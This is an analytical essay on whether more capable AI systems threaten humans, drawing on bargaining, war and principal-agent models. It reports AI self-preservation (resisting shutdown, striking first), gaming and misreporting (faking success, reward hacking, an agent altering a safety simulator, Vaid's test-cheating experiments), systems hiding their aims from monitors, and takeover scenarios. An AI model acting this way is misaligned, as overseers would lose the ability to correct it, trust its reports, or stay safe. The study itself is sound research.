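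A and B can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal, as long as A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by no more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. That limit is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the stakes but only about five points when it destroys a twentieth, so less destructive wars leave less room for disagreement.

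Even an obvious gap in power does not guarantee agreement. In 416 BC Athens told the small island of Melos to submit and pay tribute. According to Thucydides, the Melians admitted that the Athenians were far stronger but hoped that luck, the gods and their Spartan kinsmen would save them. The Spartans did not come, and Athens took the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of how a war would turn out. Nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and the weapons would be unfamiliar too. A biological weapon, for instance, might not affect a machine. Machines may also weigh evidence differently from people.

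He anticipates the reply that a hard question may be equally hard for both sides, so they could agree that the odds are unclear. He answers that people have particular reasons to be overconfident, since many doubt that AI systems could ever be more than obedient tools. Anyone who holds this view will put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

The two sides also can't simply show each other their strength. Each has a reason to bluff, and some advantages, such as a secret way into an opponent's computers, lose value when revealed. Intelligence is especially hard to display, because a less capable opponent may not understand how it would lose. A chess beginner can't see a grandmaster's winning plan but can look up the grandmaster's rating, whereas people facing a new kind of machine would have no comparable record of results.

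### When one side expects to fall behind

Sometimes the two sides agree about everything and still fight. Suppose the pot produces an income of 1 every year forever, and both sides value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the pot is worth 10 today. War would still permanently destroy a fifth of the income. A and B are evenly matched this year, but both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 95% next year.

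If B fights now, it has a 50% chance of receiving 0.8 a year forever, which is worth 4.0. If B waits, A can offer at most the whole pot this year, which is worth 1. From next year A could expect 0.76 a year by fighting, so B could keep at most 0.24 a year, which is worth 2.16 today. Waiting is worth at most 3.16 to B in total, so B attacks.

Both sides would have preferred to split the income equally forever, which is worth 5 to each. A might sincerely promise this, but once its chance of winning reached 95%, it could get more by breaking the promise, and nobody could stop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

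If A's chance of winning had been 95% from the start, B would have expected only 0.4 from fighting and would have settled. So two parties who would settle under a long-standing gap may fight when a gap of the same size is about to open.

The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose A's chance of winning rises over three years instead of one, to 65%, then 80%, then 95%. A would then be willing to give B the whole income for those three years, because it expects to do so well afterwards. That makes waiting worth up to 4.46 to B, more than the 4.0 from fighting at once, and neither side would do better by attacking at any later point. Goldstein cites another paper by Fearon for the general point that rational parties may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power.

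Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of an attack meant to prevent a power shift. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to grow stronger. Goldstein expects AI to become more powerful as developers use more data and computing power. He thinks this might happen in sudden jumps, and even faster if AI systems improve themselves.

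In this model, only the side that is falling behind has a reason to strike first, and in Goldstein's case that side is humanity. An AI system that understood this might attack before people did. This danger can exist even if neither side is hostile beyond wanting a larger share of what is at stake, so asking only whether the cleverer side is hostile would miss it.

Some compromises would shift the balance of power. People might want to be able to switch an AI system off. The system might resist this and want permission to improve itself, since survival and greater ability would help it with almost any goal. Accepting an off switch would weaken the system in every later negotiation, while permission to improve itself even a little would strengthen it. Goldstein thinks such disputes are unusually hard to settle.

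### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein thinks that if a war did break out, people and machines would struggle to keep it limited. He assigns each side a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing whatever the other does, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

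The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a river, a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. A government that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory. The data centres it runs on may also be in cities, where people could not easily attack them without killing residents.

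This problem comes from how different the two sides are. Two groups of humans could still spare each other's cities and civilians, even if one group were far more intelligent.

### When victory costs almost nothing

The bargaining range is as wide as the share of the pot that war would destroy. If the stronger side could win with little destruction, the range would nearly close. If A had a 99% chance of victory and war would destroy 1% of the pot, A would demand at least 98.0% and B would concede up to 99.0%. A deal is still possible, but a disagreement of only about one percentage point would be enough to prevent it, and A might not think the last 1% worth the trouble of negotiating.

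For this reason Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that strategic models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the disparity in power grows. Someone building a patio has no reason to negotiate with the ants there, since they have nothing to offer that the builder couldn't take and can't do enough damage to change the plans.

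The gap argument is strongest here, because a large gap by itself removes the usual reason to bargain. The stronger side no longer needs to take the weaker side's losses into account. But the gap still doesn't give it a reason to attack. A hiker who sees an ant-hill usually walks around it, and most ants live on land nobody wants to build on. The outcome therefore depends on what the stronger side wants and whether it cares about the weaker side, as it would for Hume's imagined creatures, who were too weak to resist humans.

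The weaker side may be able to make its defeat more harmful to the winner. Retreating armies have burned their crops for this reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests an emergency system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if people were losing to AI. This might badly harm an AI system while doing much less harm to people, who can manage with ordinary computers. But the emergency system would have to work against an AI that knew about it and had strong reason to disable it first.

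### A prisoner's dilemma with machines

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein argue that present law makes conflict with advanced AI more likely. They think an AI system is in dangerous strategic competition with people only if its goals conflict with theirs, it can anticipate their decisions and plan around them, and it has at least moderate power. They set aside systems too weak to escape human control. They also set aside systems strong enough to reliably defeat humanity, since no law would affect those.

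They model the remaining cases as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or leaves the other alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

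Salib and Goldstein base these payoffs partly on the fact that AI systems are legally property. A company will want to replace or retrain a system that only partly serves the company's aims, and a system that foresees this has a reason to prevent it. Threatening the system with punishment does not deter it further, because it already expects people to delete it.

This war comes from distrust and the advantage of striking first, much as in Hobbes, and Salib and Goldstein borrow the term "state of nature" for it. A gap in intelligence plays no part, because the payoffs are the same for both sides. The result also depends on the payoffs they chose. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would do better to stay peaceful when the other did. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could represent the situation and say they chose this one partly because it is the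 hardest to solve.

### Giving machines contracts

Their remedy is to give such AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They don't think a right not to be deleted would be enough, because it only moves value from people to the AI systems. People would therefore be tempted to withdraw it, and the systems would expect them to.

Even if people kept their word, that kind of right works only for some payoffs. In the game above, it could raise what the system gets when people exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and reduce what people get from 5,000 to 3,500. The system would then rather obey than fight, and people would still rather exploit it than leave it alone. But if exploiting a system that doesn't fight back were worth only 3,999 to people, no transfer would satisfy both sides, because the system would need more than 1,000 to obey.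 That would leave people with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone.

A contract not to start a war would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. A court can enforce each deal, and each makes both sides better off. In their example, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned 5,001. That is more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking a peaceful partner, which gives both sides a reason to keep trading.

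The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that accounting for it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the parties are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to them than the one before, the total value of the trades can never exceed 3,000, however many there are. But if millions of trades took place every day, the discount on each would be tiny and the argument would still hold.

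The model also fixes the reward for an attack at 5,000, however rich the two sides become. In reality, trade would give each side more to steal, and a patient AI system might trade for years and attack later. Salib and Goldstein recognise a similar danger, that a system might use its earnings to become powerful enough to stop needing people. They propose forbidding AI systems from investing in weapons, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. If a system had money and contracts, a court could at least take them away.

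Trade doesn't guarantee peace, even when it benefits both sides. In a game where the two sides can trade, each should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides a visible reason to expect cooperation.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies involved people who needed roughly the same things and could all do useful work for one another.

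### What the weak have to offer

According to the forum post *AGI & War*, Garett Jones argued that superintelligence need not lead to disaster, citing as evidence that the powerful already live beside people they could easily rob. If strong countries prefer trading with weak ones to destroying them, a superintelligence might too. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, for example, but occupying it would be very difficult and would ruin much of what makes Mexico valuable as a trading partner.

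According to the post, however, this works only because most of today's economic value comes from people, who are hard to steal or control. If AI systems could do the same work for little more than the cost of running them, people would live mainly off their property, which is much easier to take. A conqueror could then seize Mexico's land and minerals, replace Mexican workers with copies of its own AI systems, and lose little trade.

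By the standard economic principle of comparative advantage, a weaker party can still have something to sell, however much better the stronger party is at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half the time, but she would lose $500 worth of work, so she hires Betty. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines, so that it could use its chips for something it valued more.

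They admit that this fails if people use up the resource the machine is short of. A system short of electricity would prefer not to share it with people, and might let them starve. The example of Alice and Betty also assumes that Alice can't take Betty's house. Comparative advantage shows that trading with someone is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than robbing them. If trading with a neighbour brings in 1 a year and owning the neighbour's land would bring in 10, the gains from trade won't protect the neighbour. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that Betty can live on what she earns.

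The Cherokee had traded with European colonists and then the United States for generations. They had farms, a written constitution and, in 1832, a favourable ruling from the Supreme Court. But settlers in Georgia wanted their land, where prospectors had found gold, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave. The ruling did not protect them because the stronger side controlled both the courts and the army. People who gave legal rights to AI systems would face the same problem if the systems later became stronger than them.

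Trade also does not explain why, in Hanson's example, workers don't rob retired people, who own plenty of property but do little paid work. Besides fear of punishment and reprisal, Hanson mentions in Quillette that violent seizures are hard to coordinate, and that even very powerful organisations usually seek broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards.

In the bargaining model, these deterrents make attacking less worthwhile, even though the potential victims do nothing to create them. Retired people are safe because other strong people would object to an attack on them. Such protection is probably the best hope for a side that can neither fight nor work, but it requires some of the strong to have a reason to object. If AI systems held most of the power, people would need some of those systems to be willing to protect humans against the rest.

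### Do wars happen between equals?

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether equality or inequality between states is more dangerous. Many realists think a balance of power keeps the peace because, as *The Balance of Power and War* explains, nobody can stop a state with a large advantage from imposing its will. Others think a clear advantage keeps the peace, since the weaker state doesn't dare fight and the stronger one often doesn't need to.

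The bargaining model on its own supports neither view, because the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is equally wide whatever their odds of winning. The model predicts more wars where states are more likely to misjudge those odds or expect them to change.

*Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* reports no consistent relationship between the distribution of power and war in the international system as a whole. For pairs of states, however, many independent studies suggest a link between war and parity (roughly equal power). The political scientist Douglas Lemke finds such a link in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though its strength varies by region.

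Equal power seems to matter most when one side is dissatisfied with the existing order, since two contented neighbours have little to fight about. *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* treats parity as the opportunity for war and dissatisfaction as the willingness to fight. It uses unusually large military build-ups as a sign of how committed each side is to changing or defending the existing order. Lemke also finds that dissatisfaction is associated with war.

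Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, likewise concludes that parity can be less stable than inequality, especially when the dominant state is satisfied. He cites a study of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992, in which imposed settlements lasted longer than negotiated ones. He also quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's complaint that deterrence theory could not explain why the United States had not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. The United States also did not use its nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union in the 1950s to start a war.

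However, Zagare reports that states which start conflicts tend to be stronger than the states they attack. Wars could still be most common near parity, since a state with a modest advantage may be the most likely to attack, but the finding means an advantage can tempt a state to use it.

The answer can also depend on how researchers compare countries' power. Zagare says both world wars occurred under parity, but by Walt's figures, the coalition against Germany in the second outspent it on defence by more than four to one. Germany looks much closer to an equal when compared with each opponent separately. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, criticises earlier research for overlooking alliances and geography. Hegre, in *Gravitating toward War*, finds that larger and more powerful countries fight more, and that most studies don't properly account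 for size. Two large countries are more likely to fight than two small ones, even when the countries in each pair are equally matched.

A lack of wars between very unequal states is also only partly reassuring. Some weak states avoid war by giving in, as the model predicts. Other weak states and peoples no longer exist. Statistics on wars between states leave out much of colonial history, because the conquering governments did not recognise their victims as states. They omit, for example, the war in Tasmania in the 1820s, when British colonists fought Aboriginal people who had no guns at first, no allies and little that the colonists wanted except land. By the mid-1830s almost all of the survivors were living in exile on a small island.

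## Whether a more intelligent agent takes more from those it serves

A more capable agent could also gain at people's expense while working for them. Doctors and fund managers know far more than the patients and investors who rely on them, and they don't always put their clients first. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal has the agent do some work, but their interests differ and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does.

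Agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the pay it would have accepted. If rents rose steeply with intelligence, people would have reason to fear very intelligent agents even where the law was secure and nobody was armed.

### How an agent earns a rent

Suppose an employer hires a worker for a task that succeeds with probability h if the worker makes an effort and l otherwise. Effort costs the worker c. The employer sees only whether the task succeeded, so it pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. It cannot fine the worker, and the worker has no better offer elsewhere.

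A worker who makes an effort expects to gain hb − c, and one who coasts expects lb. Effort is therefore worthwhile if:

b ≥ c/(h − l)

At the lowest bonus that meets this condition, the worker's expected gain is:

hc/(h − l) − c = lc/(h − l)

This gain is the agency rent. If h is 0.8, l is 0.4 and c is 1, the bonus has to be 2.5. The worker then expects to earn 2, of which 1 makes up for the effort and 1 is rent.

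If the worker learns to fake success, a worker who coasts still does the job properly only 40% of the time but appears to succeed 70% of the time. The necessary bonus then rises to 10 and the rent to 7. If a coasting worker could appear to succeed 80% of the time, the employer could infer nothing about effort from apparent success, and no bonus would induce the worker to try.

The rent exists because pay can't be negative. If the employer could pay 1.5 for success and charge 1 for failure, the worker would still make the effort, but its expected pay would exactly cover the cost of that effort. Competition has limited power to reduce the rent. A rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 2, but that bonus is too small to get the rival to make the effort.

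Intelligence could affect any of the terms in the formula, though it is not one itself. A worker who is better at hiding things can raise the apparent l, which increases the rent. A worker who is better at the job might raise h to 0.9, which reduces the rent to 0.8. If greater ability raised both h and l by 0.1, the rent would rise to 1.25, but an employer who valued success at 10 would also gain 0.75. The theory doesn't determine which of these effects would be largest.

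In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that an AI supervisor doesn't know everything its subordinate agents have read, can't interpret their internal parameters and may not see their reasoning. The subordinates can therefore have information the supervisor lacks without being more intelligent than it is.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

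In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe that unfolds as people hand more work to AI. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Christiano expected police systems to reduce complaints and create a false sense of security, and advisers to convince investors that they are having an impact. Training might also produce systems that seek influence and game whatever standard people apply to them. In the end, an automated company might take the money for itself.

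Robin Hanson saw this as a claim about agency. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog, he took Christiano to mean that more capable AI systems would collect such large rents, and serve people so badly, that people would end up far worse off than without them. He replied that nothing he knew of in a very large economic literature supported this. According to Hanson, economists have found that agency is harder when:

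- agents can hide more of what they know and do;
- outcomes are noisier;
- either side is more impatient or more averse to risk;
- agents are harder to replace or find it easier to coordinate;
- principals can threaten more extreme outcomes.

Greater intelligence is not on the list. Hanson writes that these models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and are therefore "infinitely smart", yet the resulting rents are typically modest. He expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people who get twice as much done would also lose about twice as much to rents.

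He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He says it is far from obvious that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off, and he suspects they would leave the child better off.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of real monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in 1483. His uncle and protector, Richard, deposed him within three months and probably had him killed. In Siam in 1629, a chief minister deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that Hanson's evidence comes from economic life, where strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

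These cases are better evidence about power than about intelligence. Advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, so we would need to know whether they depose children more often. Even if they do, intelligence might not be the reason, because children also lack experience, allies and soldiers of their own. Richard III had soldiers and a claim to the throne, and a less intelligent uncle with those advantages might have done the same.

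Christiano objected that the child monarch competes with other rulers. If a neighbouring king acquires much cleverer advisers, the child has to rely more on clever advisers too, and hand over decisions that the child can no longer follow. Each adviser might be worth having even as the child gradually stops governing.

He also denied that his scenario requires unusually large rents. In his view, even ordinary rents make AI systems richer as a group, which matters because humans used to have no competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Suppose AI helps an economy grow from 100 to 300 and AI systems come to control 60% of it. People then have 120, up from 100, but they no longer control most of what happens. How the systems use their share is a separate question from how they earned it. Agency rents would not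 include harm done with that share, just as they would not include the death of an employer whose bodyguard saved up her wages, bought a gun and shot them.

Hanson replied that the original scenario was clearly about agents failing the people they worked for, and that the worry about relative wealth was old. His reading was fair, since much of the scenario describes systems that mislead people while seeming to help them. But the literature he cites is about the size of rents, so it can't rule out the danger Christiano says he had in mind.

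### Principals who understand less than their agents

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020 and concluded that there was little in the literature to support or refute it. They searched widely and asked several economists who specialise in contracts, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. One of those economists, Takuro Yamashita, explained that such papers are rare because economists often study how a sophisticated company takes advantage of its customers' mistakes, and in those models the company is the principal.

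An agent's infinite intelligence is much less alarming if the principal is infinitely intelligent too. The worked example shows why. Suppose a real success is worth 10 to the employer:

| | Bonus | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker can't fake success** | 2.5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Worker can fake success** | | | |
| Employer knows and pays enough for effort | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Employer knows and pays no bonus | 0 | 0 | 4 |
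| Employer doesn't know | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

An employer who knows about the faking will pay no bonus and let the worker coast. The rent of 7 never arises, because the higher bonus is worth paying only if success is worth more than 20. Because this employer can always choose to pay no bonus, it never gets less than 4. An employer who doesn't know keeps paying the bonus of 2.5 to a worker who coasts and fakes, and gets 2.25, less than it would get by offering no bonus.

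Carlier and Davidson's second point was that most models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. But many stories of AI disaster begin with an action nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example in which someone rewards a machine for reducing carbon dioxide, without realising that it could do this through a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett said such a model was easy to write down, and that economists may pay it little attention because its conclusion is so immediate.

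The worker in the example would secretly destroy something worth 1,000 to the employer for a bonus of 2.5, if doing so guaranteed an apparent success. An agent that collects only modest rents can therefore still cause catastrophic losses. Hanson himself distinguishes rent from "agency failure", in which the principal gets less of what it wants even if the agent gains nothing.

Hanson answered that real employers are also unaware of many things. He argued that if models that leave out this ignorance failed to explain real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. This is reasonable for ordinary jobs, where people have long experience of how workers can misbehave, but nobody has comparable experience of agents far more capable than any human.

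Most of the literature also assumes that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable for AI systems about as intelligent as people, partly because people would stop using systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. It is less reasonable for systems powerful enough to ignore a court or to prevent people from switching them off. People and those systems would again be rivals who must bargain or fight.

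Christiano had argued separately that economists usually represent a difference in intelligence as a difference in information, even when the principal could in theory work out the missing facts. Hidden information is on Hanson's list, so intelligence would matter if Christiano is right. Hanson replied that only certain information causes trouble, such as how hard an agent is working, and that he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have more of it. But an agent that is better at faking success does have more of it, which is why the rent in the example rose from 1 to 7.

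Hanson also said that some models pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge extra rents. That would be direct evidence against the gap argument, so a reader on an internet forum asked which models he meant. Hanson linked to a search for "principal agent" and, when asked again, to a narrower search and three papers. The reader reported that in all three the agent was less rational than the principal, or both were equally limited. The reader had also checked five review papers Hanson had cited and found no model of the kind he described. The exchange doesn't show that more intelligent agents take more, but it produced no model that supports Hanson's claim that they don't.

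### Recent models of AI agents

AI systems don't receive wages, so economists have had to adapt the theory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers who neglect their shareholders, doesn't work on AI agents. Carlier and Davidson suggested that computing power could replace wages. None of the models below varies the intelligence gap between principal and agent itself, though some vary the agent's ability while keeping the principal's means of control the same.

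*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) varies what the AI system knows. In one example, a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a treatment but not which ones, and would treat nobody without the system's advice. The system receives a fact about each patient that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the fact identifies exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system tells the doctor who they are. At worst, a hostile system gets the doctor to treat the other 60%, with a report that is still consistent with everything the doctor knows. Giving the system more information therefore raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The doctor can limit the harm by giving the system only facts that single out a small group of patients.

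In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) varies how much computing capacity companies install. The companies' AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a score that is worthless to the owners, and they divert some capacity to raising the score. Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But it also increases the risk of a loss to the whole economy, which makes honest work less rewarding. As a result, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. However, a company could double its capacity without making its AI more intelligent, by running a second copy of the same system.

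Two models from March 2026 come closer to varying the gap in intelligence. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that an agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out, even if it partly shares the principal's aims. In a simple case of the model, two qualities matter equally but the evaluation covers only one, so the agent gives the unevaluated one half as much weight. If the amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, an agent with 100 units of effort produces 13.4 units of value out of a possible 14.1, and an agent with 400 units produces 26.8 out of 28.3. The loss and the benefit both double, much as Hanson expected.

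Wang and Huang conjecture that this pattern stops holding once an agent is capable enough to make its work harder to evaluate. Beyond some threshold, the agent would benefit from putting effort into confusing the evaluator, and greater ability could leave the principal worse off. They call this a "capability trap". The gap argument depends on a result of this kind, but they have not proved it, and it assumes that the evaluation does not improve as the agent does.

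Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, using a model without pay or rents. In the model, an agent pursues a fixed objective that only approximates what people want. In one of their examples, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing safety simulations. A sufficiently capable agent might risk a much larger blackout by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then altering the simulator so that the grid still passes. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get its changes accepted.

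They show that, under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what people want, and that a suitably limited agent can do better than no agent at all. But much depends on those conditions. They assume that pursuing an arbitrary goal competently is far worse than acting at random, that learning how good one outcome is reveals little or nothing about most others, and that people can't correct the objective along the way. Even a twelve-year-old monarch, by contrast, can usually dismiss an adviser who starts to do harm.

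*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 experimental finding that more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on a badly specified reward but did worse at what their designers wanted. In those cases, greater ability led to worse results because the reward was wrong and stayed the same.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that an AI with somewhat different values may still be worth using for particular tasks if it knows more or has better options, but that trusting it with every decision requires nearly identical values. They compare delegating to AI with hiring a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. They assume that the human and the AI are both perfectly rational, so the human may know less than the AI but never reasons less well.

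*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a principal who knows neither what an AI system wants nor what it can do. Systems can hide abilities but can't fake them. If abler systems have aims closer to the principal's, the principal can give more freedom to systems that demonstrate ability, and does as well as if it knew everything about them. If abler systems have worse aims, the principal would like to restrict them more, so they hide their ability. Testing them is then useless, and the best the principal can do is set the same limits for all. The model assumes how aims vary with ability, and the evidence on how AI systems behave as they become more capable is mixed.

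Bergemann and colleagues also describe a weak monitor that oversees a much stronger system. The monitor can't tell what the right action is and may have aims of its own. But if the designer chooses the right set of rewards for the monitor to pick from, the monitor will pick one that leads the strong system to do exactly what the designer wants. A less capable overseer can therefore still secure the designer's preferred outcome. This result depends on the monitor being able to see how far the strong system's aims differ from the designer's, for example by reading its reasoning, and a more intelligent system may be better at concealing that difference.

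## How AI systems differ from very capable humans

Developers can often read an AI system's reasoning, which is not possible with a gifted person's thoughts. Most other differences between the two also have little to do with intelligence. Some of these differences make an AI system more of a threat than an equally capable person, and some make it less of one.

| Difference | Effect on the threat | A matter of intelligence? |
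|---|---|---|
| Developers can copy AI systems | Raises it | No |
| Copies often behave alike | Raises it, mainly by making rare failures larger | Mostly not |
| Motives come from training | Could raise or lower it | No |
| AI systems need chips, power and people | Lowers it for now | No |
| People can test, copy and retrain them | Lowers it while the tests work | No, but a wide gap makes testing harder |
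| Their abilities are very uneven | Lowers some dangers more than others | Yes |

### Copying and numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run a great many copies.

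His example, which adapts a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumes 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might soon be billions of them.

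Karnofsky chose these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but large numbers of AI agents are no longer hard to imagine. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly two billion could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, so it doesn't mean two billion skilled workers.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how much work copies of an AI model can already do. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, about as much as 440 people working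 full time for a year. The number of agents was not enough by itself, since 10,000 first-year students would almost certainly have failed in the same 88 hours.

The AI systems in Amodei's country of geniuses are both numerous and brilliant. Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be a threat through their numbers even if none were more intelligent than a person. His argument relies on what Walt called aggregate power, which includes population.

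But like the gap argument, it leaves out motive. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that AI systems have "for some weird reason" joined forces to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they would win. He thinks anyone who agrees that they would win should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the copies would be a threat. Bhutan, for example, is still independent even though India has well over a thousand times as many people.

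One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the systems side with one another against people, so his argument depends heavily on whether they would.

### Would AI systems act as one side?

Barnett pointed out that clever people do not band together against everyone else. He expects AI systems to get better at coordinating only gradually. If he is right, people would notice power concentrating and could respond before the harm became extreme. He expects humans to hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people, and he would leave the problem of flawless coordination to our smarter descendants.

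Barnett also doubts that the systems would amount to one agent. Different companies train different models, and customise the same model for different uses. Even exact copies might each want things for themselves, as identical twins do. A single person, company or country also seldom holds more than 80% of the power among its peers. Power among species is much more concentrated, so this comparison depends on whether AI systems are more like a new species or more like people, companies and countries. Barnett still guesses that there is about a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years, which is low only compared with other estimates in this debate.

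Barnett's argument relies on people acting on the danger once they notice it, but governments noticed climate change decades ago and have been slow to act. AI systems might also quickly get better at coordinating if they came to share a grievance, such as having no legal rights. Barnett takes this possibility seriously and suggests giving them rights before it happens.

Copies can also do harm together without coordinating. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of deciding to sabotage its employer. If they decide independently, about ten will do so, and about 990 will be left to stop them. If they always make the same decision, the average number of saboteurs is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no agent will sabotage the employer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will, leaving none to stop the sabotage.

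Real copies fall somewhere in between, as Vaid found in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them to report a task they could not complete and not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the answer it expected. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

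| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, having seen only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, having seen a teammate's cheat that the system accepted | 94% |
| Having seen a cheat after an AI reviewer judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The same model with the same instructions could be mostly honest or almost entirely dishonest, depending on what its teammates had done. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

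The agents imitated one another rather than conspiring. They read one another's work in an open record, and they needed no shared aim beyond getting their own code accepted. Similarly, in a bank run, each depositor sees others withdrawing money and does the same, and the bank can fail although nobody planned to ruin it. Imitation is easier to stop than a plot, because the participants aren't trying to keep it going. Vaid planted honest agents in the networks, and their warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

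Still, imitation could make a conspiracy easier. As Barnett observed, human plotters risk exposure each time they recruit someone. If copies of one model tended to react to the same news in the same way, a plotter might only have to act where they could see it, without recruiting them.

### Teams that nobody is in charge of

Groups of AI systems can also do harm because they coordinate badly. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) showed that well-behaved agents can behave worse as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why by giving the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of that agent, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

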